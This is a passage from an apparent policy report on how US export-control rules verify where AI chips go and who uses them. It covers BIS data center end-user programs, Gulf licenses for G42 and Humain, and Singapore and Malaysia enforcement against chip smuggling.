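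Matching is much weaker against an operator that lies. Suppose the operator has received all 1,250 servers and sold 100 of them to a broker. It knows roughly what its suppliers told BIS, so it reports 1,250, and the counts match. To detect the sale, BIS would need to send an officer to open a random sample of servers from the suppliers' lists. With 8 percent missing, a sample of 59 would have about a 99 percent chance of exposing the fraud, unless the operator had replaced the missing servers with convincing substitutes.

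The officer would need the suppliers' serial numbers for this, and the 2024 rule does not explicitly require them in either set of reports. The distributor reports quantities, values and classification numbers. H100 and B200 chips share a classification, so a company could sell its newest servers, buy older ones to replace them and still match the reported quantity and classification. The declared values might reveal the swap, but a list of serial numbers would be far better. BIS could have asked for one as a condition of approval.

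Customer reports are even harder to verify, because no shipping record shows who rents a chip. BIS could at least compare the reported use with the data center's capacity. Ten thousand chips can supply about 43.4 million chip-hours in a 181-day half-year. If the reported customers used 30 million, the other 13.4 million were either idle or sold to someone the company had left out of its report. Electricity records could help BIS determine which, but the rule did not require them.

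A hidden customer would not need much of that spare capacity, because BIS's November 2026 threshold for rented computing power amounts to 7.6 percent of this data center. An operator could describe that much capacity as idle without attracting notice. An honest operator might also give a wrong account if a Chinese company had rented the chips through a subsidiary whose name did not reveal its ownership.

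The timing of the reports is another limit. A server that arrived on January 2 and left a week later would not have to appear in a report until July 15, when it could already have been running in Shenzhen for six months.

Self-reporting works best against mistakes, careless suppliers and fraud by outsiders. Against a dishonest operator, it mainly puts a signed figure on file for an inspector to check later. This depends on BIS reading the reports soon after they arrive. That would have been a demanding new task for an agency already slow to process its inspection results.

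### How a company could lose its status

The 2024 rule gave BIS wide discretion to revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part, and Section 748.15 does not restrict it to a fixed list of grounds. A false application, an unreported change of owner or a refusal to admit inspectors would be obvious grounds, but BIS could also act without any misconduct.

Some of the original program's largest participants have already lost their status. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix to bring into their Chinese factories almost anything they needed to make memory chips, except the most advanced lithography equipment. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed both companies' Chinese units from the list, along with a former Intel factory in Dalian, effective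 December 31, 2025. The threat of revocation is therefore credible, but a data center investor could reasonably worry that an operator would lose its status because of a change in US policy rather than its own conduct.

Revoking an operator's validated end-user status stops future deliveries but does not recover the chips it already has. Revocation would hurt a company that planned to buy each new generation of chips. An operator that had received its whole order and meant to resell the chips would lose very little, although it could still face penalties for violating the EAR.

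The conditions could also end without any decision about the company. If BIS later dropped the license requirement for an item in that country, the company would no longer have to meet the VEU conditions for that item, but BIS could still review records of the earlier shipments.

### The universal and national versions

About 15 weeks after BIS created the program, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split it into a universal VEU, for companies based in the United States or close allies, and a national VEU, for companies based in most other countries. National VEU status required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke that status if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

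The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. A universal VEU could place at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could put up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 outside the allied countries, including at most 70,000 in Saudi Arabia. To install 10,000 chips in Saudi Arabia, a company needed about 143,000 in total. Only the largest cloud companies could have built at scale in the Gulf this way. National VEUs had separate ceilings on computing power.

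BIS needed a worldwide count of each company's chips to check a percentage of its worldwide total. Every February 1 and August 1, each VEU had to report its chips by facility, including those of its parent companies and subsidiaries, and account for any that were lost, damaged, broken, relocated or resold. The 2024 reporting requirements had covered the chips a company had received and currently held, but had not explicitly required it to explain losses. Under the new rules, an operator could try to hide diverted chips by reporting them as broken, which BIS partly anticipated by requiring verifiable disposal procedures.

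Read literally, the clause on installed chips left out data centers in countries not on the allied list, where the risk of diversion was greatest. This was probably a drafting error, because the next clause covered total computing power in every permitted country.

The security terms were much more specific than in 2024. Data centers had to meet standards equivalent to those for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and their server areas could have no windows. They needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to detect tampering with the hardware, screen anyone who could enter the building unescorted, and report theft or loss in transit within 30 days. They also had to report most Chinese stakes in their ownership. A universal VEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under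 its authorization.

An accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that the data center met the security standards. This addressed part of the trust problem, because the assessor could discover that the access controls described in the application did not exist. But no outside assessor had to certify the number of chips, so BIS still relied on the operator's count and its own power to audit.

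| | General VEU, from 2007 | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Universal and national VEUs, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible places or companies | Sites in China and India | Data centers in countries where AI chips need a license, except D:5 | Universal: US and allied companies. National: companies from most other countries, with a government arrangement |
| Cap on computing power | None | None in the rule, but BIS could set conditions | Universal: 25% outside allied countries, 7% in any one of them, and 50% outside the US for American companies. National: separate ceilings |
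| Regular operator reports | None | January 15 and July 15 | February 1 and August 1 |
| Outside assessor | None | None | Annual security attestation |

These terms were never tested in practice. Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, and the main security standards would not have applied until January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

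### What remained after May 2025

BIS's announcement removed nothing from the regulations. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included section 748.15 and all the VEU supplements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* still contained the detailed 2024 application requirements, although the program depended partly on a rule the agency had promised not to enforce.

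Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* describes guidance in which BIS clarified that its promise applied only to license requirements based on a chip's destination, and only when no company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country was involved. The guidance clarified when exporters still needed a license, but not which version of the VEU program a data center could join. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" in this period about which parts of the rule remained valid.

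The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and also amended part 748, which contains the VEU program. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS removed "most of" the rule, including the export classification for AI model weights. Several terms of the universal and national versions of the VEU program relied on that classification, and those two versions would make little sense without the rest of the rule.

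BIS created the October 2024 program before the Diffusion Rule. Because BIS presents its later amendment as a rescission of that rule, the amendment most likely reversed only the rule's changes and returned section 748.15 to something like its 2024 form. But BIS could have used the same amendment to close the program altogether, so an operator would need to check the amended section before relying on it.

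The November 2026 rule extended the license requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. If the 2024 wording is in force, data centers in Johor can therefore apply to the program for the first time.

### Has BIS approved any data center?

No operator is publicly known to have received Data Center VEU status, though this does not prove that none has. Exporters may use the authorization only for companies named in Supplement No. 7, so the current edition of that list would show any approval. The version that BIS published with the October 2024 rule carried over companies in China and India from the older program.

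The circumstantial evidence points to little or no use of the program. BIS expected only ten applications. Companies would also have had good reason to wait, because BIS replaced the terms after about 15 weeks and said four months later that it would not enforce the replacement.

The United States also used a different method to give the United Arab Emirates easier access to AI chips. In a rule effective July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to receive the chips without a license. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (BIS, 2026) is a new list of the approved companies, which include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and eight American companies. BIS had designed the Data Center VEU for this kind of buyer, and the new list would have been less necessary if these buyers had already held that status.

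### Speed, leverage and trust

Alan Estevez, who led BIS in 2024, defended the program as combining faster exports with rigorous vetting. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported BIS's view that data centers faced more barriers to entry than applicants to the older program. Faster exports would have most helped operators that bought repeatedly from several suppliers. An operator placing one large order with one supplier could have done almost as well with an ordinary license and avoided much of the paperwork.

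The stronger argument for the program is that it gives BIS leverage. BIS could offer faster deliveries in exchange for customer lists, logs and access to the building. It could also concentrate its few inspectors on a short list of known sites. BIS would still learn something useful if a company applied and then withdrew when asked about its owners.

The program was voluntary, which limited its value for catching diversion. A company that intended to resell its chips could seek an ordinary license and avoid a semiannual report on its customers. The operators most willing to join were probably large companies with compliance departments and reputations to protect. Inspecting them would still have been worthwhile, since a large cloud company can unknowingly rent computing power to a barred user, but a good record among validated end-users would be weak evidence about the rest of the market.

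VEU approval also removed a check that BIS has under ordinary licensing, where it can question a buyer before each new approval and refuse the next application if the answers are poor. A VEU receives the chips first and may not have to account for them until months later. BIS could justify this by inspecting VEUs often enough to make up for the lost reviews, but the 2024 rule set no minimum number of visits.

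The program burdened applicants, but the lack of known approvals doesn't show that the burden was too heavy. The program's terms were stable for only 15 weeks, which was too short for many companies to prepare an application, let alone for four departments to judge it. There is also no record of semiannual reports from approved data centers, so it is unknown how often the reports exposed missing chips.

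## License terms for Gulf data centers, 2025–2026

The United States approved large Gulf data centers through agreements with the UAE and Saudi governments and through licenses for individual buyers. After BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the 2023 license requirement still covered both countries, so BIS could attach conditions to each large order. According to Morgan Lewis, the administration used these deals to apply many of the Diffusion Rule's controls case by case. These controls included know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller or cloud provider finds out who its customer is and how the customer will use the chips.

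### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Its first project is a campus planned for 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. The official description, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long and mentions "joint commitments" to protect the technology without listing them. The governments also agreed to form a working group within 30 days to carry out the deal and monitor progress.

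G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with several US companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is only for the big US cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments promised to work together to improve know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but did not say who approves a provider or on what grounds.

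Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, a government-backed AI company. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its report to Congress that both countries could now invest in advanced US chips "under strong security conditions", but it did not describe those conditions.

### How many chips

The UAE deal allowed for up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and much of the rest to American operators in the region, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the first licenses under the deal, in October 2025, were only for American companies such as Oracle. G42, which had obtained licenses under the Biden administration, had to wait until November, when the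 U.S. Department of Commerce authorized it and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100.

| Buyer | Authorized in 2025 | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
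| Microsoft, in the UAE | The equivalent of 60,400 A100s | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s, under earlier licenses |
| Oracle and other US operators in the UAE | Number not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Microsoft published its own figures in November 2025. They can't be compared directly with the others, because the A100 is a much older and slower chip than the GB300.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2 percent of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reports that Nvidia had agreed to ship Humain 18,000 GB300s before the license was granted. The license covered those chips and almost as many more.

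### What is public and what is secret

Commerce announced that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that some details were still unsettled when Commerce announced the approvals.

The license conditions are secret. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce withholds license applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them would serve the national interest. Outsiders therefore don't know how often G42 and Humain must report, or whether their reports include serial numbers and customer names. They also don't know how often US officials may enter the buildings, which customers the companies must refuse, or what the penalty is for a breach. The UAE agreement's "joint commitments"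 are unpublished too. By contrast, anyone could read the Data Center VEU program's reporting duties in the regulations.

One condition is known indirectly through Just Security, which writes that the UAE licenses limited China's ability to use the data centers remotely. It does not say how the limit worked or whether it covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

There are good reasons to keep details such as a building's guard schedule or network design confidential. The secret terms could also be stricter than those of the VEU program. But GAO found that BIS has removed agreed conditions from licenses before, and outsiders could not tell if it did so here.

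### Inside G42's data centers

G42 runs its licensed chips under a set of rules for its buildings, networks, staff and customers, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it developed the rules with guidance from both governments and aligned them with NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls for its own computer systems. Most public information about the rules comes from G42 or from Semafor, which interviewed a company spokesperson.

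G42 screens workers and visitors and bars Chinese nationals from working in the data centers. It buys hardware only from Western countries, to avoid hidden access built in by a Chinese supplier. It also keeps the servers physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker who breaks into a camera cannot reach the chips through it.

G42 also screens customers, but it has not published its criteria or said how far it traces a customer's ownership and funding. This is the most important missing detail for end-use verification, because a Chinese developer would probably rent through a company with no obvious link to China.

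Once a customer is using the chips, G42 continuously monitors and logs activity. Its systems can flag unusual changes in computing load, including patterns that suggest a customer is training a very large AI model. This could expose a customer that claimed to be, say, a small retail business. It would be less useful against a front company that said it was training models and lied only about who owned it.

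The last step is the audit. In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight" by both governments. He did not name the auditors or say who would receive their findings. UAE oversight of G42 is also not fully independent, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An independent check therefore depends on the US government or on an outside auditor whom G42 can't easily dismiss.

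Much of this environment protects against break-ins, in which a thief could copy a valuable AI model from the servers. But a paying customer doesn't need to break in, so encryption and locked doors don't help detect whether G42 has given an account to the wrong company.

### The 2026 assurance framework

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add an "assurance framework" that would give US officials much more information about its regulated chips. G42 would verify where each chip is and who has physical control of it, and would use cryptographic methods to track the work the chips are doing. It would combine this information in a continuously updated "common operating picture" and share it with regulators through "structured engagement channels".

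This could be a large improvement on periodic reports. If someone unplugged and removed a server, it would quickly disappear from the tracking data. US officials could also compare the tracked work with what each customer said it would do.

Officials would be relying on G42's equipment unless they could test it. A dishonest operator might feed the tracking system false data or leave some chips out from the start, so BIS would still need to inspect a sample of the chips. Even accurate tracking would show only which account had used a chip, and BIS would have to find out who was behind the account.

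G42 has called the tracking "token-level" but has not explained how it would work. It also has not said whether US officials would see raw records or only a summary, or whether they could look without asking first.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the plan to a House committee. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him calling it a "pilot" undertaken "on a voluntary basis" that "could" give American policymakers total transparency. His remarks do not confirm that anyone in Washington was using the system.

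The UAE describes the tracking more confidently than the State Department does. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as already running and covering every workload. The embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes US partners as already having continuous visibility of the chips. (Pax Silica is a US-led technology partnership that the UAE joined in January 2026.) In a statement about a March 26 working group meeting, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department called the existing environment "already operational" but said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture.

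| Claim | Who makes it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The Regulated Technology Environment is in operation | G42 | Yes, from the State Department |
| It was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines | G42 | None in Commerce's announcement of the license |
| Customer screening and logging work as described | G42 | No published test |
| Outside auditors check it regularly | UAE ambassador | No named auditor or published finding |
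| US officials can follow the chips continuously | UAE embassy | No. The State Department described the system as still being explored |

The approval claim comes from a G42 press release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. BIS granted the license, so it presumably found G42's plans acceptable. This is weaker evidence than an inspection, because BIS would have been judging a description of the safeguards.

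### What BIS changed in July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists largely of US allies, and removed it from the groups for missile and chemical weapons concerns. Countries in A:5 could normally buy AI chips without a license. BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE but exempted buyers on a new list. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that BIS kept the requirement for the most powerful chips by relying on wording from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it was otherwise refusing to enforce.

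The list covers UAE government agencies but not state-owned corporations. It also includes G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The American companies have no deadline, but the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to BIS to stay on the list.

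Other companies can ask to join the list. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Commerce Secretary to decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which sat on the committee that judged VEU applications, have no stated role. BIS will assess the "compliance capabilities and track record" of each company that wants access to military and other sensitive goods, but the rule sets out no similar test for chips.

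The Bureau of Industry and Security justified easing export controls for the UAE by citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Core42's chief executive argued that the change would strengthen AI security (reported in Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

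Saudi Arabia got no such exemption. Humain still needs licenses, so BIS can still require it to report.

### Which checks became optional

The exemption has no published security standard. A listed company can receive chips without sending BIS an inventory, naming its customers or agreeing to inspections. G42's Regulated Technology Environment and its assurance framework therefore appear to be voluntary for new deliveries, unless the unpublished commitments between the two governments require them.

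The change probably also affected chips G42 already had. Under section 750.7(i) of the EAR, exporters and foreign buyers no longer have to follow a license's conditions once the same item can be shipped without a license. On that reading, the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025 stopped binding G42 as license terms after about eight months. Just Security likewise concludes that the limits on Chinese remote access ended because the licenses no longer applied.

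The exemption does not override the EAR's restrictions on military and weapons uses or on buyers with Chinese parent companies. Exporters must still keep records, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to continue their full reviews of customers and end uses. BIS can still make end-use checks, but for new deliveries its officers will have no license listing an approved quantity and the buyer's promises.

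The exemption applies only if "all end users" are on the list. This probably doesn't stop G42 from renting chips to an unlisted company. BIS had long treated renting computing power as different from exporting a chip, so the end user here is most likely the company that has the hardware.

The exemption covers only chips in the UAE, so G42 would have to follow the ordinary rules for any other country. Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered" access for G42, but it goes too far in warning that the company can now buy millions of chips for data centers abroad as well as at home. The access is also temporary, and the April 2027 deadline gives Washington an opportunity to ask for reports again. If G42 does become an American company, US courts and agencies will be able to reach it more easily, though the chips and customer records will still be in Abu Dhabi.

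### Are a few large sites easier to check?

Large data centers are easy to find, and the chips in the Gulf sites should be fairly easy to count. If 35,000 GB300s arrive in Nvidia's standard racks of 72 chips, they fill about 486 racks. An officer could count every rack in a day, then open a random sample to check the chips inside. The racks are also heavy and need liquid cooling, so they would be harder for a smuggler to move and resell than ordinary eight-chip servers.

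The American companies are a further safeguard. If Microsoft or Oracle let chips disappear, it could face large penalties at home and would risk its licenses elsewhere for a small part of its business. G42 wants many more chips than it has received, so it also has a strong reason to prevent the ones it has from disappearing. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues more broadly for the Gulf partnerships because they allow the United States to build technical safeguards into the infrastructure from the beginning.

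These advantages mostly help verify where the chips are. Finding a barred customer may be harder in a large data center, because the customer accounts for a smaller share of the activity. BIS's November 2026 threshold for rented computing power is less than 1 percent of the computing power of 35,000 GB300s. An American partner can help find such a customer only if it can see the customer accounts, and public descriptions of the Abu Dhabi campus don't specify which partners can.

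The commercial stakes are a reason to doubt that Washington will inspect these data centers rigorously. Commerce reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and the UAE reaffirmed those pledges when BIS eased the controls. An inspection that found a serious violation at G42 could disrupt investments that Commerce itself had negotiated.

President Trump's family also has financial ties to the Emirati side. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The UAE investment fund MGX had used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. BIS promised MGX "favorable" reviews of its license applications. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to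 testify about that decision, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

All of this makes the secrecy a more serious problem, because the public has to trust officials whose department has something to lose from a bad finding. It does not show that BIS skipped an inspection or ignored a bad result. Industry praise should also carry limited weight. The chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras called the July change "good policy" in The Edge Singapore, but G42 is Cerebras's largest customer.

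The war with Iran has made verification harder. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Inspectors may be unable to visit a site under attack. An operator could also claim that missing chips had been destroyed, and an officer would need to see the wreckage or its serial numbers to check.

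No inspection result for a G42 or Humain data center is publicly known. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published only a worldwide total of end-use checks for fiscal 2025, with no figures for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. That fiscal year ended before Commerce approved the November licenses, so the total could not include checks on chips delivered under them. BIS could publish how many visits its officers made and how many chips they examined without giving thieves useful information.

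## Host-government cooperation in Southeast Asia, 2025–2026

Washington had less leverage in Southeast Asia than in the Gulf, where it could ask for access in return for chips. Most Southeast Asian buyers needed no license until November 2026, so BIS depended largely on what Singapore and Malaysia were willing to do under their own laws.

### Why BIS needs consent

US law applies to an American chip in Johor, but under international law US officials may not search a building or seize records there without Malaysia's permission. An export control officer posted to Singapore can ask an operator to open its server room. If the operator refuses, the officer can only record the refusal.

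A host government can block a visit even when the operator is willing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes officials leaving requests unanswered, preventing visits from being scheduled, or repeatedly postponing them. A delay can help a smuggler almost as much as a refusal, since a crew can load a few dozen servers onto trucks in a day.

### What a host government can add

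A host government's police can stop a witness from leaving the country. When BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Singapore's police interviewed the company's chief executive the same day and impounded her passport, because she lived abroad and could otherwise have left. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, calls the BIS visit "voluntary". BIS could question her but had no power to keep her in Singapore.

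Police needed foreign customs records to find out where the servers in the Megaspeed case went, because the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Singapore's declarations could show only where the companies said the servers were going. If filled in truthfully, Malaysian import records could show whether the servers arrived, and export records could show whether they left again.

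The host government also keeps company registers, which list directors and shareholders. Investigators can use them to check whether a buyer and its supposed customer have the same owner, though nominees can hide this.

Electricity records offer a rough test of whether the chips are in the building. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,250 servers running at full load need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If the utility's meter shows the whole site drawing 3 megawatts, most of the servers are idle or missing, and an inspector has a good reason to visit. An operator would find the meter reading harder to falsify than its own inventory. But the reading would not reveal the loss of 5 percent of the servers, because ordinary changes in workload affect power use by more than that, and it does not show who is renting the rest.

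### Singapore: prosecuting false statements

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says companies should still take such controls into account, and that it does not condone using fraud to get around them. Police therefore look for breaches of Singapore law, and in the AI chip cases they have investigated whether buyers broke it in what they told the server makers.

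In February 2025, police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, a Singapore company. They allegedly told Dell that Aperia would be the end user of the servers it was buying. The third man, a Chinese national, allegedly told a supplier falsely that a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" would be the end user.

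A week later prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of deceiving Super Micro as well, and charged the third man under the Computer Misuse Act, according to Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025). In April 2026 prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with conspiring to deceive Dell. The Singapore Police Force was investigating 22 people and companies, according to its *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies, but the ministry mentioned no convictions in its November statement.

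Because Singapore's prosecutors charged fraud, they have to prove that a buyer dishonestly gave its supplier a false end user. They don't have to prove that anyone broke US law or that the chips reached China. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that the servers went on to Malaysia, and that may be enough to show that Aperia didn't keep them.

A trader who ships the servers to China without ever making a false statement has not committed this kind of fraud, and neither has an operator that keeps its chips where it said it would and rents them to a Chinese company. Such cases would need a different law.

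Singapore prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the cases involved transactions worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). If each eight-chip server cost $300,000, that would buy 1,300 servers, or 10,400 chips. The figure is rough because prices vary and officials said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Even if all of those chips were H100s and reached China, they would make up less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

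Customs officers took part in the raids and investigations, but the ministry does not describe any routine inspection of AI chip cargo. Investigations that start from suspicion can catch a company that has left false documents, but they are less likely to find one that nobody suspects.

Singapore offered more help after the United States announced its new chip rule in November 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could help US officials check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later, he said the two governments were trying to work out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). If the mechanism gave BIS standing permission to visit, its officers would no longer have to negotiate each visit. The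 prime minister did not say whether the mechanism would let them see customer records or arrive without notice.

### Malaysia: permits for chips that leave

Malaysia controls AI chips leaving the country but not those entering it. The Strategic Trade Secretariat, an office in the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), handles the permits. The Royal Malaysian Customs Department holds the border records, and giving it false information about the chips is a serious offense under the Customs Act.

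Malaysia's export requirement dates from July 14, 2025. The *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, 2025) covers exports, transit and transshipment (moving goods from one carrier to another on the way to a third country). Its main thresholds match the American ones, and it also applies to servers that contain the chips.

Suppose a company in Johor wants to send 40 H100 servers to Shenzhen on October 1 and suspects that the buyer has links to a weapons program. It must notify the secretariat 30 days ahead, by September 1. If the authorities decide that the shipment may proceed, the company must apply for a permit and attach the manufacturer's classification of the product and a reexport license from the country where the chips originated. If BIS has refused that license, the application is incomplete.

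Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) says that Malaysia, like Singapore, does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. In practice, the directive brings the US licensing decision into Malaysian law. Malaysian officers can stop a shipment because it has no Malaysian permit, without applying US law. But the directive doesn't specify what a company should attach when US law requires no reexport license, for example when the company returns broken servers to the United States.

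It is also unclear how many shipments the directive covers. Exporters must notify only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity", which the Strategic Trade Act defines as supporting weapons of mass destruction or doing business with people who do. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the same limit. A smuggler could argue that supplying an ordinary AI company in Shenzhen is not a restricted activity.

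MITI describes a broader rule. When it announced the directive, it said that all exports of these chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). It repeated this in a November 2026 statement carried in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). One paragraph of the directive supports this reading by requiring "any person" who intends to export the chips to apply for a permit. However, the legal basis is a power to control goods linked to weapons of mass destruction, so a defendant could contest the broad reading.

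A larger weakness is that Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so officials would have to use customs declarations to work out how many chips should be in the country. They also can't look up who uses the chips, because Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, but these are terms of a company's contracts and don't create a public record.

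Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, shows why inspectors need to know more than who owns a data center building. According to MITI, Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centers and brought in its own servers. An inspector who asked the building's owner to list its own equipment could miss all of Speedmatrix's servers.

Malaysia is considering a law to fill some of these gaps. Companies planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister described the requirement as applying to new projects. It would be much more useful for verification if it also covered existing data centers and made operators update the chip count each year.

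### Malaysia's changing response in November 2026

The government's statements about Speedmatrix changed quickly once the Megaspeed case became an international scandal. On November 10, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. On November 12, he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers.

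On November 13, MITI said it was working with Customs to find out whether anyone had reexported the companies' chips. It added that any visits to the data centers had been routine monitoring and did not mean it had cleared Speedmatrix. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia.

Those statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that officials had not checked the export records before saying they saw no problem. By then the directive had been in force for 16 months. A few days later, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from Customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

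### When a host government blocks a visit

On October 7, 2022, BIS adopted a policy for cases where a government's inaction prevents an end-use check. If the government has not allowed the check within 60 days of the request, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If there has still been no check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

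| Day | If the host government has still not allowed the visit | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | BIS requests the visit | None |
| 60 | BIS adds the company to the Unverified List | Exporters can't use license exceptions to supply it, and need a written statement from it for shipments that require no license |
| 120 | BIS begins the process for the Entity List | If the agencies agree, exporters need a license for the items named in its entry |

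The Unverified List is a fairly weak penalty. Before November 2026, a listed company in Malaysia could generally still buy AI chips without a license once it had given the seller the required statement. The Entity List is much more serious, because BIS usually refuses licenses for sales to companies on it. The End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that also judges validated end-user applications, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

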